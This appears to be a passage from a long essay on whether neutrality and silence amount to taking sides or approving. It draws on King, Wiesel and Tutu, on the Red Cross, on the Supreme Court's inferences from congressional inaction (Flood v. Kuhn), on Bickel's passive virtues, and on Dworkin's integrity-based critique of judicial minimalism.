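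The researcher would also need to estimate what would have happened if the Court had acted differently, including the effects on people outside the case, such as the schoolchildren the justices had in mind in *Naim*. Close votes help because the other outcome was a real possibility. Linnie Jackson's petition failed by one vote, and so did Hardwick's challenge. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority in *Bowers*, said in 1990 that he had probably made a mistake. But close votes are a small and atypical share of the Court's work, and even if one vote had changed, we still would not know whether officials would have obeyed the ruling.

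## The moral case against neutrality between unequal parties

The best-known objection to neutrality is that when one side in a conflict is much stronger, people who stay out help it win. Martin Luther King Jr., Elie Wiesel and Desmond Tutu all made this argument. It is strong in the cases they had in mind, but it depends on conditions that their famous quotations leave out.

Police arrested King in April 1963 for marching in Birmingham, Alabama, in defiance of a judge's order, according to The Gospel Coalition's *An Annotated Guide to Martin Luther King's Letter from Birmingham Jail*. Eight white clergymen had just published a statement calling the demonstrations "unwise and untimely". King (1963), in *Letter from a Birmingham Jail*, answered that Black residents had already waited. The previous September, merchants had promised to remove humiliating racial signs from their stores, and the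 local movement had stopped demonstrating in return. Most of the signs stayed up, and the few that came down soon went back. The movement then postponed its campaign twice more because of a mayoral election. King had almost concluded that the "white moderate", rather than the Ku Klux Klan, was the greatest obstacle. Such moderates shared the movement's goal but objected to its methods and kept advising it to wait for a better time. King thought that time itself was neutral and that segregationists had used it better.

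In *Acceptance speech*, delivered in Oslo, the Auschwitz survivor Wiesel (1986) said, "We must always take sides. Neutrality helps the oppressor, never the victim." He took this view because the world had known what was happening to Europe's Jews and had kept silent.

Tutu imagined an elephant standing on a mouse's tail and warned anyone who claimed to be neutral that "the mouse will not appreciate your neutrality". This Is Africa traces these words to a 1984 book by Robert McAfee Brown, so the quotation is second-hand. But *The Bishop and South Africa* (Suarez, 1984) also records Tutu saying much the same thing, that there is no "in-between position" in a situation of injustice. Tutu was describing what he and others had told mixed-race and Indian politicians who joined South Africa's new parliament, which excluded the Black majority.

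### A quarrel between two children

The philosopher Alan Montefiore defined neutrality in a 1975 book as doing one's best to help or hinder each side equally. Iwasa (2010) quotes Montefiore's main example in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. Two children are quarreling, and each asks their father for support. The father knows that the older child, who is stronger and more resourceful, will win whether he stays out or gives both the same help, so remaining neutral amounts to letting the stronger child prevail.

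Montefiore did not think this made the definition wrong. A referee who applies the rules equally expects the better team to win, and nobody complains. The children's father can behave like a referee if they are wrestling to find out who is stronger, but not if they are fighting over whose turn it is with a toy, because strength has nothing to do with who should get it.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz used the example to separate neutrality from fairness. Raz thought that the father is neutral but unfair to the younger child, and that in some circumstances there is no reason at all to be neutral. On this analysis, the younger child's complaint should be that neutrality was the wrong policy, not that the father was secretly biased.

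Raz also distinguished people who treat both sides equally on principle from people who merely happen to do so. A father who ignores his children's quarrel because he is watching television treats them equally, since he helps neither, but he can hardly claim credit for being even-handed.

### Neutral aims and unequal effects

Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* defines what it means for a state to be neutral between rival ideas of the good life, but its definitions also fit other conflicts. A state is neutral in aim if it adopts no policy with the aim of making one of those ideas more or less successful. It is neutral in effect if nobody would expect its policy to affect those ideas unequally, compared with a suitable baseline.

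A policy with a neutral aim can still favor one side. Patten imagines legislators who give the majority's church official status only because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. They have no opinion on whether the religion is true, yet most people would say that the state has taken a side. Aims are also hard to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that officials may have several motives and need not reveal them. The weaker side in a conflict can therefore often judge a policy only by its effects.

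The father can be neutral in his aim without being neutral in his effect. Suppose the older child wins nine in ten quarrels with the younger when he stays out, and five in ten when he makes them take turns. His aim in staying out is neutral, because he wants them to learn to settle things themselves. Yet the older child wins four more quarrels in ten than if he had made them take turns, though no more than when he is away at work. Staying out therefore has an unequal effect only if the baseline includes an intervention he could have made.

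Raz thought we have no rational way to choose among such baselines. His example is Uruguay, which had no ties with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have sold both countries a useful commodity that only one lacked. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to start supplying that country to be neutral. But most people would say that a neutral country must not start supplying one side with military goods during a war.

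The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that countries go to war with reasonable expectations about who will supply them, and that a third party stays neutral by acting as those countries expect. Iwasa objects that reasonable people can expect different things. The Birmingham case supports this objection, because many white Alabamians presumably expected their ministers to keep quiet, while King had expected white ministers, priests and rabbis to be among his strongest allies.

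Equal effects also become harder to achieve as the number of parties grows. In Iwasa's example, one person wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, so a government can treat them equally by providing 1, which is five units away from each. If a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Almost every policy therefore fails a strict test of equal effects, and failing it cannot be a serious fault by itself. The critic of neutrality also has to argue that the stronger side is doing something wrong.

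### Bystanders who had already taken part

Some of the people King and Tutu criticized were taking part in the conflict. The clergymen King answered had publicly criticized the demonstrations and praised the police for keeping order but, as he noted, had expressed no similar concern about the conditions that led to the protests. By Montefiore's definition they were hindering one side, and they would have been more neutral if they had published nothing.

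Tutu's complaint about the United States was similar. Under a policy called constructive engagement, Washington avoided criticizing South Africa in public, and American companies kept doing business there. Raz distinguishes narrow neutrality, which covers only what the parties want because of the conflict, such as weapons, from comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything useful in it, including food. Ordinary trade with South Africa could pass the narrow test, but it failed the comprehensive one if it strengthened the government. Tutu told Suarez that America was "buttressing" the regime. He added that it had quickly imposed sanctions on Poland when the government there moved against the Solidarity trade union.

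These cases are easier for the critic than that of the elephant and the mouse. The supposed bystanders had already acted, so nobody has to settle whether allowing harm is as bad as doing it.

### What the argument needs

Against someone who really has stayed out, the argument needs four premises:

- One side is strong enough to win if outsiders stay out.
- That side is wronging the other, and outsiders can know it.
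- Outsiders can do something that would help.
- They have no special role that depends on staying out.

Birmingham shows why it can be hard to say which side is stronger. Black residents had very little influence over the city's government, but they had money to spend. King's movement planned its boycott for the Easter season, the busiest shopping season other than Christmas. The demonstrators were not obviously the weaker side in bargaining with the merchants, and an outsider who ignored the boycott may have done them little harm. They were much weaker against the police and the courts. A critic of neutrality therefore has to say who would win a particular contest, not just which group is worse off in general.

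Weakness alone does not entitle anyone to help from others. A burglar surrounded by three police officers is far weaker than they are, but bystanders have no duty to help him escape. So the argument also depends on a wrong that outsiders can recognize.

### When each camp believes it is the oppressed one

People in most conflicts think they are the victims. Many white southerners believed the federal government was oppressing them, so an outsider who sided with whoever felt oppressed could have joined either camp.

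King offered two tests for an unjust law that do not depend on how anyone feels. A law is unjust, he argued, if a majority imposes it on a minority without being bound by it, or if the minority had no part in making it because it was denied the vote. In some Alabama counties, most residents were Black but no Black resident was registered to vote. The tests are imperfect, since a law against children driving meets both of them. But they shift the burden to the majority to justify the law, which it can do for the driving rule but could not do for segregation.

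Tutu suggested asking the victims, rather than the people responsible, whether things are improving. This is good advice when everyone agrees who the victims are, but Wiesel's speech includes a case where people disagree. He said he was sensitive to the plight of the Palestinians and that something had to be done about their suffering soon, but he deplored their methods and trusted Israel to make peace if given a chance. A Palestinian living under military occupation and an Israeli who had lost a relative in a bombing could each have taken Wiesel's "we must always take sides" as a call to support them.

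An outsider who takes a side risks choosing the wrong one. If joining the wrong side does twice as much harm as joining the right side does good, an outsider should be more than two-thirds sure before joining. An honest observer of Alabama in 1963 could easily have been that sure, but an observer of a civil war in which both armies have massacred civilians often cannot be.

This reply succeeds as an argument against taking sides when the facts are unclear or both sides have committed grave wrongs. It is a much weaker argument against objecting to a particular act. Someone who cannot say which army deserves to win can still know that a massacre was wrong and say so, whichever army committed it.

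### Whether outsiders can help

Tutu wanted foreign companies to withdraw their money from South Africa. In comments published with Suarez's interview, the novelist Alan Paton, who also opposed apartheid, said he could not understand how a Christian could advocate putting Black men out of work. According to the South African radio report that carried his remarks, two-thirds of the country's Black workers shared his view. That figure is somewhat suspect because the state ran the broadcaster.

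If Paton was right, withdrawing investment was a bad way to help, but there were other ways. The American government could have criticized apartheid publicly without putting any worker out of a job. King asked even less of white ministers. He had heard many of them tell worshipers to obey a desegregation ruling because it was the law, and he wanted them to say that integration was right. Speaking out could be risky, and some of the clergy who joined the movement lost their churches. Still, outsiders can usually say something helpful even when they cannot safely do much.

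Wiesel's statement that we must "always" take sides can't mean that everyone must take part in every conflict, because nobody could. He observed that more people were oppressed than free, and he admitted that he responded first to Jewish fears and needs. A person who has good reasons to work on one injustice is not to blame merely for being silent about another.

### The Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross visits prisoners and brings relief to people on both sides of wars. Its principles forbid it to take sides in hostilities or political controversies, because it needs the trust of the governments and armed groups that control access to the victims. In South Africa, its delegates visited Nelson Mandela and other prisoners on Robben Island and took their complaints to the authorities in private.

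The danger of losing access was real. In October 1986, an international Red Cross conference voted to exclude the South African government's delegation. South Africa responded by ordering delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross out of the country, although it later withdrew the order.

Neutrality thus helped some victims of the regime that Tutu condemned, which refutes Wiesel's "never". Wiesel's own speech includes another counterexample in its praise of Raoul Wallenberg, who saved thousands of Jews in Budapest in 1944 by issuing Swedish protective papers. Wallenberg sided with the victims, but his papers carried weight because he was a diplomat from a neutral country.

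Patten notes that people often choose neutrality for reasons that are not themselves neutral. The Red Cross, for example, stays out of political disputes so that it can relieve suffering. It gives aid according to need rather than trying to have equal effects, so the side with more wounded may receive more. *Neutrality, Political* similarly says that the kind of neutrality we should require of states depends on the deeper values that justify it. We can therefore ask whether silence is serving the victims.

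In October 1942 the International Committee of the Red Cross considered a public appeal about violations of the laws of war and decided against it, partly to protect its work for prisoners of war. That silence did not serve the Jews of Europe. The work for prisoners was valuable, but it mostly helped other people, because the committee had almost no access to the concentration camps. The committee has since acknowledged its response to the Holocaust as a failure.

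The Red Cross reply succeeds when silence gives an organization access that it uses to help the people being wronged. It doesn't apply to those with no such access to lose, including most citizens and most foreign governments. It may not apply to every relief organization either. Some of the French doctors who founded Médecins Sans Frontières in 1971 had worked for the Red Cross during the war in Biafra and wanted to be free to speak publicly about what they saw. Victims may be best off when some organizations keep quiet and others speak out.

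### The arbiter's next dispute

An arbiter who joins one side may be useless in the next dispute. After the United States and Iran broke off relations in 1980, Switzerland could carry messages between them because neither regarded it as the other's ally. If it had campaigned for one of them, even for a good cause, it would probably have lost that role.

Staying useful for future disputes is a good reason for a mediator to stay out when more disputes are likely and the parties would accept almost no one else. It is a weaker reason when the present wrong is very serious, because the harm is certain and the mediator's future usefulness is a guess. An arbiter can also lose the weaker side's trust by staying out, just as a younger child will stop asking a father for help if he never steps in.

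Ruling for one side is also different from joining it. The father can listen to both children, decide that it is the younger one's turn with the toy, and rule for the older one the next day if the facts are different. Similarly, a judge may not campaign for a party but must normally decide between the parties, and can decide for the weaker one without giving up impartiality. The arbiter's reply therefore gives judges little reason to avoid deciding, unless a ruling would damage public trust so badly that people would ignore the court in other cases, as some justices feared in *Naim*.

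## Whether silence amounts to approval

Holding back does not always mean approving of what continues, but silence can be evidence of approval. American courts have often treated Congress's silence that way, an inference lawyers call acquiescence. The reasoning is that if Congress has not overturned a court's or an agency's reading of a statute, it probably agrees with that reading.

### Baseball's antitrust exemption

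The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain interstate trade. In *Federal Baseball Club v. National League* (1922), a Baltimore club from a rival league sued the two major leagues under the antitrust laws. Justice Holmes wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the laws did not apply because baseball games were local exhibitions and travel between states was incidental to them. In *Toolson v. New York Yankees* (1953), the justices declined to reconsider the ruling, explaining that Congress had considered it without changing it and that the business had relied on it for thirty years. Soon afterward they held that the same laws did cover boxing and football. In the football case they admitted that, if the question were new, they would have no doubt that the laws covered baseball too.

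In October 1969 St. Louis traded its star center fielder, Curt Flood, to Philadelphia without asking him. Under baseball's reserve system a club could renew a player's contract every year on its own, and no other club could negotiate with him. Flood turned down a $100,000 salary, sat out the 1970 season and sued.

Curt Flood lost his challenge to baseball's antitrust exemption by five votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972). According to the opinion, members of Congress had introduced more than fifty bills on baseball and antitrust since *Toolson*. None had ended the exemption, and the few that passed one chamber would have extended it to other sports. Justice Harry Blackmun conceded for the majority that baseball was an interstate business and that its exemption was an "aberration". But he concluded that Congress's "positive inaction" showed that it did not want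 to disapprove of the earlier rulings.

Justice William O. Douglas, who had joined *Toolson* and regretted it, replied that if the Court inferred what Congress wanted from failed bills, it should also count the bills Congress had refused to pass that would have exempted professional sports in general. Justice Thurgood Marshall noted that there were only about 600 major league players. He argued that the Court, by treating baseball differently from every other sport, had cut them off from other athletes who might have lobbied alongside them. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who voted with the majority, agreed that congressional inaction was not a solid basis for the decision.

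Players escaped the reserve system in the 1970s through arbitration. In 1998 Congress finally gave major leaguers the same antitrust protection as other professional athletes, but it left the rest of baseball's antitrust exemption in place. Sullivan (1999) still counted "positive inaction" as the first barrier to ending the exemption and urged the Court to overrule *Flood*.

### When the Court draws the inference

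*Interpreting Legislative Inaction* (Eskridge 1988) lists such cases from 1961 to 1988. The list, which Eskridge calls incomplete, has 49 entries in which the Court found acquiescence and 24 in which it did not. The justices usually found acquiescence when they could show that Congress knew about the interpretation and had discussed it. When they refused, they tended to say that Congress had not known, that there was no settled interpretation, or that the interpretation was plainly wrong. Sometimes they pointed to later laws that Congress had written as if the question were still open.

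In 1970 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced that private schools that discriminated by race could not be tax-exempt charities. Bob Jones University, which forbade interracial dating, challenged the policy and lost in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). The Supreme Court relied mainly on the national policy against racial discrimination, but it also treated Congress's inaction as evidence of approval. Congress had held its first hearing on the IRS policy within a month of the announcement, and at least thirteen bills to reverse it had died in committee. In 1976 Congress extended the principle by denying tax exemptions to social clubs that discriminated, and the committee reports on that law endorsed the IRS's position on schools.

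The 1976 law is good evidence of approval because Congress passed it. The thirteen failed bills are much weaker evidence. Before 1970 the IRS granted tax exemptions to segregated schools, and as Eskridge points out, Congress left that policy alone too, although at least one member had introduced a bill to change it. Treating silence as approval would therefore mean that Congress supported the exemptions in 1969 but opposed them in 1971.

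The pattern also has large exceptions. In *Helvering v. Hallock* (1940), a tax case, the Court overruled its earlier rulings even though Congress had left them alone while amending neighboring provisions in response to other rulings. Justice Frankfurter, a prominent defender of deference to legislatures, wrote that "we walk on quicksand" when we look for a legal principle in Congress's failure to correct a ruling. A few months later, in a case about labor unions, the Court called a similar failure persuasive evidence that Congress agreed with its interpretation.

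Evidence that Congress approved of a legal interpretation sometimes looks weaker on closer inspection. In *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976), the Court held that a civil rights law of 1866 forbids racial discrimination in private contracts. In 1972, the Senate had rejected an amendment that would have kept workers from using the 1866 law, and the Court took this as strong evidence that Congress agreed with its reading. Eskridge found that the amendment had failed on a tie vote, 33 to 33. A motion to reconsider later failed by 50 to 37. Eskridge also doubts that the senators were voting on whether the 1866 law covered private discrimination.

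### Justice Scalia's objection

In 1979 the Supreme Court held that federal law lets employers adopt voluntary affirmative action plans. It reaffirmed this in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), where the majority noted in a footnote that nobody in Congress had even proposed an amendment to reject the earlier ruling, so the justices could assume they had been right. Justice Antonin Scalia called vindication by congressional inaction "a canard". He argued that Congress may leave a ruling alone because it approves, but also because members cannot agree on an alternative, do not know about the ruling, do not care, or are afraid to vote on it.

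Eskridge largely agrees, but explains why the inference is tempting. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to fetch some soup meat, he brings beef, and she says nothing. If this happens every week for a year, he can be fairly sure she meant beef. But Congress is made up of hundreds of people with different opinions, divided into two chambers. Its membership changes every two years, and most of the members who stay silent today did not pass the statute. Members also respond more readily to organized groups than to everyone else.

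The majority in *Johnson* noted that Congress had overturned other rulings on the same statute, as it did within two years when the Court let employers leave pregnancy out of their health plans. Congress still does this occasionally. Eskridge and Christiansen (2015) mention the 2009 law that overrode *Ledbetter v. Goodyear*, a 2007 ruling on pay discrimination, after Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had urged Congress in her dissent to act. But Congress would probably have left the affirmative action ruling alone even if most of its members had disagreed with it. Eskridge argues that the pregnancy ruling hurt people with organized allies, while the main losers from the affirmative action ruling were blue-collar white men, who had no comparable lobby. Unions and employers were content with that ruling because it protected them from lawsuits.

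### How much silence can prove

A simple calculation helps to separate two questions, whether silence is evidence of approval and whether it is strong evidence. The numbers are invented. Suppose we think it equally likely that a legislature approves or disapproves of a ruling. If it approves, the chance that it leaves the ruling alone is 0.98. If it disapproves, the chance is 0.90, because passing a law is hard. We then learn that it has left the ruling alone. The chance that it approves is now

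0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90) = 0.52.

The legislature's silence has raised our estimate of the probability that it approves from 50% to 52%. The silence is nearly worthless as evidence because a legislature that disapproved would probably have been silent too.

A real case suggests that a figure like 0.90 is reasonable over a short period. In 1984 the Court ruled that a ban on sex discrimination in education covered only the programs that received federal money. Eskridge found very few defenders of this ruling in Congress. Even so, a filibuster killed the first bill to reverse it, and later bills stalled. Congress reversed the ruling only in 1988, over President Ronald Reagan's veto. In 1987 it would have been wrong to infer approval from three years of inaction.

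A disapproving legislature could have a 0.90 probability of staying silent if it knows about the ruling half the time and, when it knows, manages to object one time in five. The table changes these assumptions one after another to show what would make silence more informative.

| Situation | Chance that a disapproving legislature stays silent | Chance of approval, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.90 | 52% |
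| It certainly knows about the ruling | 0.80 | 55% |
| It knows, and objecting is easy | 0.30 | 77% |
| It knows, objecting is easy, and it has a duty to object | 0.05 | 95% |

On these numbers, awareness alone is very weak evidence of approval, yet it is what the Court most often looks for. How easily the silent party could have objected matters far more. A friend who hears about a plan over dinner can easily object, so the friend's silence is better evidence of approval than Congress's fifty years of silence about baseball.

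Repeated silence adds less evidence of approval than it may seem to, because the silences are not independent. The baseball owners who could block a bill in 1957 could usually block it again in 1965. Fifteen silent Congresses in a row would raise the 52% to about 78% only if each silence were independent evidence about the same attitude.

In *Statutory Interpretation, Legislative Inaction, and Civil Rights*, Farber defends inferring approval from silence with an example of two urns. One contains only white marbles (approval), and the other is half white and half black. A white marble from one of these urns more likely came from the first. Eskridge replies with three urns: one for approval with 4 white marbles, one for disapproval with 2 white and 2 black, and one for ignorance or apathy with 44 white and 6 black. Of the 50 white marbles, 46 are in the second and third urns, so there is a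 92% chance that a white marble does not mean approval.

Seeing the marble's color raises the chance that it came from Eskridge's first urn from 4 in 58, or about 7%, to 8%. Silence therefore makes approval more likely, as Farber claims, but only slightly. Most of Eskridge's 92% comes from his assumption that Congress usually has no view. That seems plausible for most rulings, but not for the IRS policy that prompted thirteen bills.

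### A duty to speak

The law sometimes determines what silence means. If the president neither signs nor vetoes a bill within ten days while Congress is in session, it becomes law. In contract law, ignoring an offer does not normally count as accepting it, but it can if the parties' relationship gives one of them a duty to answer. These rules apply whatever the silent person privately thinks.

Eskridge believes the acquiescence cases make more sense as a rule that puts the burden on Congress to change an interpretation once it is settled and citizens and officials have relied on it. This rule is a defensible way to protect people's plans, and it requires no claim about what Congress wants. It also has less moral significance, because a court that follows it can say that Congress is responsible for leaving a law alone but should not add that Congress approves of the result.

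Even on this reading, Eskridge thinks *Flood* was wrong. A small, well-organized group had won a favorable ruling and then cited its own reliance on that ruling as a reason to keep it. Marshall had proposed in his dissent that the antitrust laws apply to baseball only from then on.

### Bickel's third option

Silence is usually even weaker evidence of approval when the silent body is a court. The Supreme Court accepts only a small fraction of the petitions it receives, so it would probably have declined to hear the challenge to Mississippi's voting ban whether or not most justices approved of the ban.

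In "The Passive Virtues" (1961), Alexander Bickel argued that a court faced with a doubtful law can strike it down, uphold it, or say nothing about its validity. People tend to assume that a court that does not strike a law down has approved it. Bickel thought that upholding a law, unlike staying silent, lends it legitimacy, because many citizens will take "the Constitution permits this" to mean that the law is consistent with the country's principles.

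The flag-salute cases support this. If the justices had refused to hear the first one, West Virginia's board of education would have had no opinion by Justice Frankfurter to copy into its own flag-salute requirement. Justice Jackson feared that the precedent in *Korematsu* would be used in a similar way.

To take the third option, a court needs ways to avoid deciding. It may find that the person suing lacks standing, meaning a suitable personal injury, or that the dispute is not yet ripe, meaning it has not developed far enough. It may also hold that the Constitution leaves the question to the political branches. Bickel wanted judges to consider timing when they used such doctrines. "No good society can be unprincipled; and no viable society can be principle-ridden," he wrote. His model was Abraham Lincoln, who, in Bickel's account, always thought slavery deeply wrong but considered public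 opinion in deciding when and how to attack it.

Bickel defended the Court's refusal to decide in *Naim v. Naim* whether states could ban interracial marriage. Seidman argues that avoiding the case harmed Naim as much as a ruling for Virginia would have, so any advantage lay in how the public saw it. Upholding the ban would have legitimated open racism. By avoiding the case, the justices were betting that *Brown* would make the headlines and that hardly anyone would notice *Naim*.

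### Gunther's reply

The law professor Gerald Gunther answered Bickel in 1964 with "The Subtle Vices of the 'Passive Virtues'". According to *Chief Justice Roberts Advocates the Passive Virtues* (Dorf, 2006), Gunther's main charge was that a decision not to decide is still a decision, and is worse than an ordinary one because it is covert. Gunther also mocked Bickel for insisting on complete devotion to principle a fifth of the time. If judges must follow principle when they rule but may follow politics when they choose whether to rule, they are acting politically in a great many cases.

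Bickel never answered this. Seidman suggests he didn't because the passive virtues work only if judges mislead the country about what they are doing, which Bickel could hardly say in print.

Gunther argued that judges who stay silent have made a choice and owe the public an honest reason for it, a demand that Dworkin later pressed much further. This argument differs from the endorsement claim because it does not require showing that a silent court approves of the law before it. It is strongest where the law requires a ruling, as it did in *Naim*, because the justices could escape only by pretending that the record was unclear. It is weaker where Congress lets the Court choose which cases to hear, because the Court deceives nobody when it uses that discretion openly. People may still object to the reasons they suspect.

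But covertness affects what silence communicates. Bickel's silence withholds approval only while the public either doesn't notice it or accepts the technical explanation. People who see through the explanation will look for the real reason, and approval is an obvious candidate.

### A court that fears defiance

An essay on SCOTUSblog dismissed the passive virtues as little help in understanding the contemporary Court. Sunstein has recently reconsidered them in *The Supreme Court's Current Dilemma*. He asks readers to suppose that the executive branch is taking an unusual number of legally doubtful actions, that it might disobey a court order, and that perhaps 40% or 50% of the country would side with the president in a confrontation. He thinks the argument for silence and narrow rulings is unusually strong in such times, because the justices might make a mistake whichever way they ruled,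 and because they might need to protect the Court so that it can confront the president later over something more important.

Sunstein does not firmly endorse this. He recognizes that critics would call such silence cowardice, and that many people would ask what had happened to the Constitution if the Court said nothing while officials violated it.

The strategy has two further practical difficulties. First, the Court cannot avoid acting on an emergency application, as *Labrador* showed. Even if it avoids saying whether the policy is lawful, as it did in *CASA*, the government can present a favorable order as a victory. Second, preserving the Court's authority helps only if the Court later uses it. The justices did return to birthright citizenship within about a year of *CASA*. But after *Giles*, which rested partly on a similar fear of defiance, Black voters in Alabama had to wait for Congress.

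### When people infer approval anyway

In October 2014 the Supreme Court refused to hear appeals from five states whose bans on same-sex marriage lower courts had struck down. It gave no reasons, and such a refusal does not decide whether the bans were constitutional, but many observers concluded that most of the justices supported same-sex marriage. The inference was sensible, because a majority that meant to uphold the bans would have had a strong reason to step in before thousands of couples married. Not everyone drew that inference, and a month later a federal appeals court upheld the bans in four other states. The Supreme Court reversed that decision the next year, in *Obergefell*.

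People are more likely to infer approval from silence when the silent party usually speaks up. The clergymen who criticized the demonstrations in Birmingham had already commented on the city's affairs, so their silence about segregation was more telling than a stranger's would have been. Observers also infer approval when they overestimate how easy it would be to object. Someone who thinks of Congress as a single person will see its fifty years of silence about baseball as strong evidence of approval. Sometimes a party benefits from encouraging this inference, as the baseball owners did when they told the Court that Congress had only ever moved to widen their exemption.

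A judge who declines a case can prevent much of this by explaining why in a few sentences. Justice Kavanaugh did so in the case on Maryland's rifle ban. The justices who turned away the challenge to Mississippi's voting ban could have done the same. In *Naim* an honest explanation would have been harder to give. The justices would have had to tell the country that they were leaving a probably unconstitutional law in force because they feared how white southerners would react, and saying so could have provoked that reaction.

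## Dworkin's argument from integrity against minimalism

Gunther wanted judges who hold back to give honest reasons for doing so. Ronald Dworkin asked for more because he thought every ruling, however small, commits a judge to some principle that the judge must be ready to defend and apply in other cases. Minimalism seemed to him to excuse judges from doing this. Sunstein, his main opponent on the question, conceded several of Dworkin's points over the years but not his conclusion.

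### Integrity and the untraceable pills

Dworkin's argument rests on integrity, his requirement that judges read the law as one coherent set of principles that applies to everyone. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he illustrates it with a statute that would make abortion a crime for women born in even years and legal for women born in odd ones. This might be a fair compromise, since each side of the abortion debate gets about half of what it wants. Dworkin objected that the state would treat two women differently although no principle could justify the difference.

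Integrity also governs how judges use past decisions. As the philosopher David Brink explains in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law* (2015), Dworkin compares a judge to a writer who adds a chapter to a novel that others have begun. The writer has to respect the existing plot and characters while making the whole book as good as it can be. A judge's interpretation should likewise fit the earlier decisions and be morally attractive, but these aims can conflict. Before *Brown*, the principle that separate schools could be equal fit the precedents much better than the principle that racial separation denies people equal respect. Integrity could still favor equal respect, although Brink notes that Dworkin never made clear how much fit a judge may give up for a better principle. According to The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts*, a review of Dworkin's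 essays, judges who follow this method may move the law in "dramatic and novel directions".

In "In Praise of Theory" (1997), Dworkin describes a woman injured by a drug that several companies sold. She cannot prove which of them made the pills she took. The question is whether she may sue them all and have each pay in proportion to its share of the market. California's supreme court had allowed something close to this in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women had caused cancer in some of their daughters.

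Her lawyer might begin with earlier cases on dangerous products and argue that companies that profit from a risk should share its costs. The companies' lawyer will answer that this conflicts with a principle throughout accident law, that people pay only for harm they have caused. The judge then cannot settle the question from drug cases alone and has to ask why causing harm matters to liability, and perhaps what accident law is for. Dworkin calls this move to more general principles justificatory ascent. Most cases never require it, because lawyers start with the narrow problem and look further only when they run into a conflict, but a judge cannot know in advance whether one will arise.

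Sunstein thought judges could usually decide cases by comparing them with others. Dworkin replied that analogy without theory is blind. In 1948 California's supreme court let an injured man recover damages from two hunters who had both fired carelessly in his direction, although he couldn't show which had hit him. A drug company resembles those hunters. It also resembles a reckless driver who was on the same road when someone else caused an accident, and who owes the victim nothing. To choose between these comparisons, a judge needs a view about which similarities matter.

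Sunstein can accept most of this. His judges do use modest principles when they compare cases, and people are often surer of a particular result than of any theory that would explain it. Dworkin never demanded a complete theory in every case. They disagree mainly about what a judge should do when somebody shows that a modest principle conflicts with another part of the law. Dworkin thinks the judge has to take up the more general question. A minimalist might rule for the woman, say that her case is unusual, and leave the conflict for later.

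### Judging, agreeing and explaining

In the same essay Dworkin divides an official's work into three responsibilities. Judgment is deciding for oneself what the law requires. Coordination is working with people who disagree, so that nine justices can produce a ruling. Exposition is explaining the ruling to the public.

He used this division to answer Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a result, or on a modest principle, without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. For example, one person may support a law protecting endangered species because she thinks animals matter in themselves, and another because he hopes rare plants will yield medicines. They can pass the law without settling whose reason is better. Sunstein argued that judges should often do the same, because it saves time, leaves room for moral views to change, and shows respect for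 the losing side, since the court does not tell them that their deepest convictions are false.

Dworkin accepted incomplete theory when judges coordinate with one another and explain their decisions, but not when they judge a case for themselves. A justice may reasonably sign an opinion that gives only some of the reasons if a fuller opinion would lose a needed vote. But before nine justices can look for common ground, each must have a view about who should win, and the advice to agree on as little theory as possible doesn't help them form one.

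Dworkin also distinguished how judges should reason from how much power they should have. Someone can hold that judges must reason from general principles and still want to abolish judicial review. This weakens one of Sunstein's standard objections, that ambitious judges take moral questions away from voters, because that objection concerns power. A country could address it by forbidding its courts to strike down statutes, but its judges would still have to decide what the drug companies owe. The distinction also means that even if Dworkin is right about how judges should reason, he needs a separate argument that nine unelected justices should have the last word on abortion.

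### Attempts to avoid the moral question

In "The Forum of Principle" (1981), Dworkin attacked two theories that were meant to let judges review statutes without making moral choices of their own. One was that judges should follow the intentions of the people who wrote the Constitution. Dworkin doubted that there was a single intention to discover, because many people took part in writing it and what they hoped for could differ from what they expected.

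The framers' intentions can also be more or less general. Brink illustrates this with the Eighth Amendment in the American Philosophical Association newsletter. Its framers may have been thinking of torture on the rack and burning at the stake, but they wrote a general ban on cruel and unusual punishments. A judge who asks whether Mississippi's lifetime voting ban violates the amendment could follow the framers' examples or their principle. The judge cannot settle which to follow from the historical record, because the choice depends on why the framers' intentions should bind anyone today. Brink thinks Dworkin's biggest worry was that judges who followed the examples would leave individual rights underenforced.

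The other theory came from the law professor John Hart Ely, who wanted judges to keep the democratic process open and fair and leave other values to legislatures. Dworkin replied that judges cannot repair a democratic process without a theory of what makes a process democratic. To strike down laws that rest on prejudice, they also have to distinguish prejudice from moral conviction. The supporters of Georgia's law against gay sex would have said they were acting on conviction, and a judge could hardly assess that claim without considering the morality of the law.

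*Law's Empire* argues against a broader position that Dworkin calls passivism, the view that judges should defer to other branches of government on almost every contested constitutional question. Defenders of passivism say that a deferential judge leaves the Constitution as it is. Dworkin replies that a judge who allows executions changes the Constitution if, correctly interpreted, it forbids them, just as much as a judge who forbids executions changes it if it permits them. We have to interpret the Constitution to know which judge is overstepping, and a general preference for deference cannot replace that interpretation.

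Passivists usually fall back on an appeal to democracy. In a 2009 review of Sunstein's *A Constitution of Many Minds* for The New York Review of Books, Dworkin calls this argument popular but weak because it assumes that democracy means only majority will. He thinks that under the American Constitution, majority rule is fair only if all citizens' basic rights are secure, so a judge who protects those rights also protects democracy.

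Many people reject that account of democracy. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that citizens disagree about which rights people have, and doubts that unaccountable judges should settle the matter. Dworkin's reply shows that Waldron and the passivists are also making a moral argument, though it does not refute Waldron.

### What waiting costs

According to Dworkin's review, the Supreme Court both protects individual rights and shapes the country's constitution over decades, and these two jobs can conflict. A justice thinking about the long term may prefer to recognize a controversial right in stages. Sunstein generally favored this over refusing to rule, which he would reserve for rare cases in which a ruling might provoke a serious or even violent backlash. In Dworkin's examples of the gradual approach, the Court could have required states to give same-sex couples the benefits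 of marriage without the status, or struck down only those abortion bans that threatened women's health.

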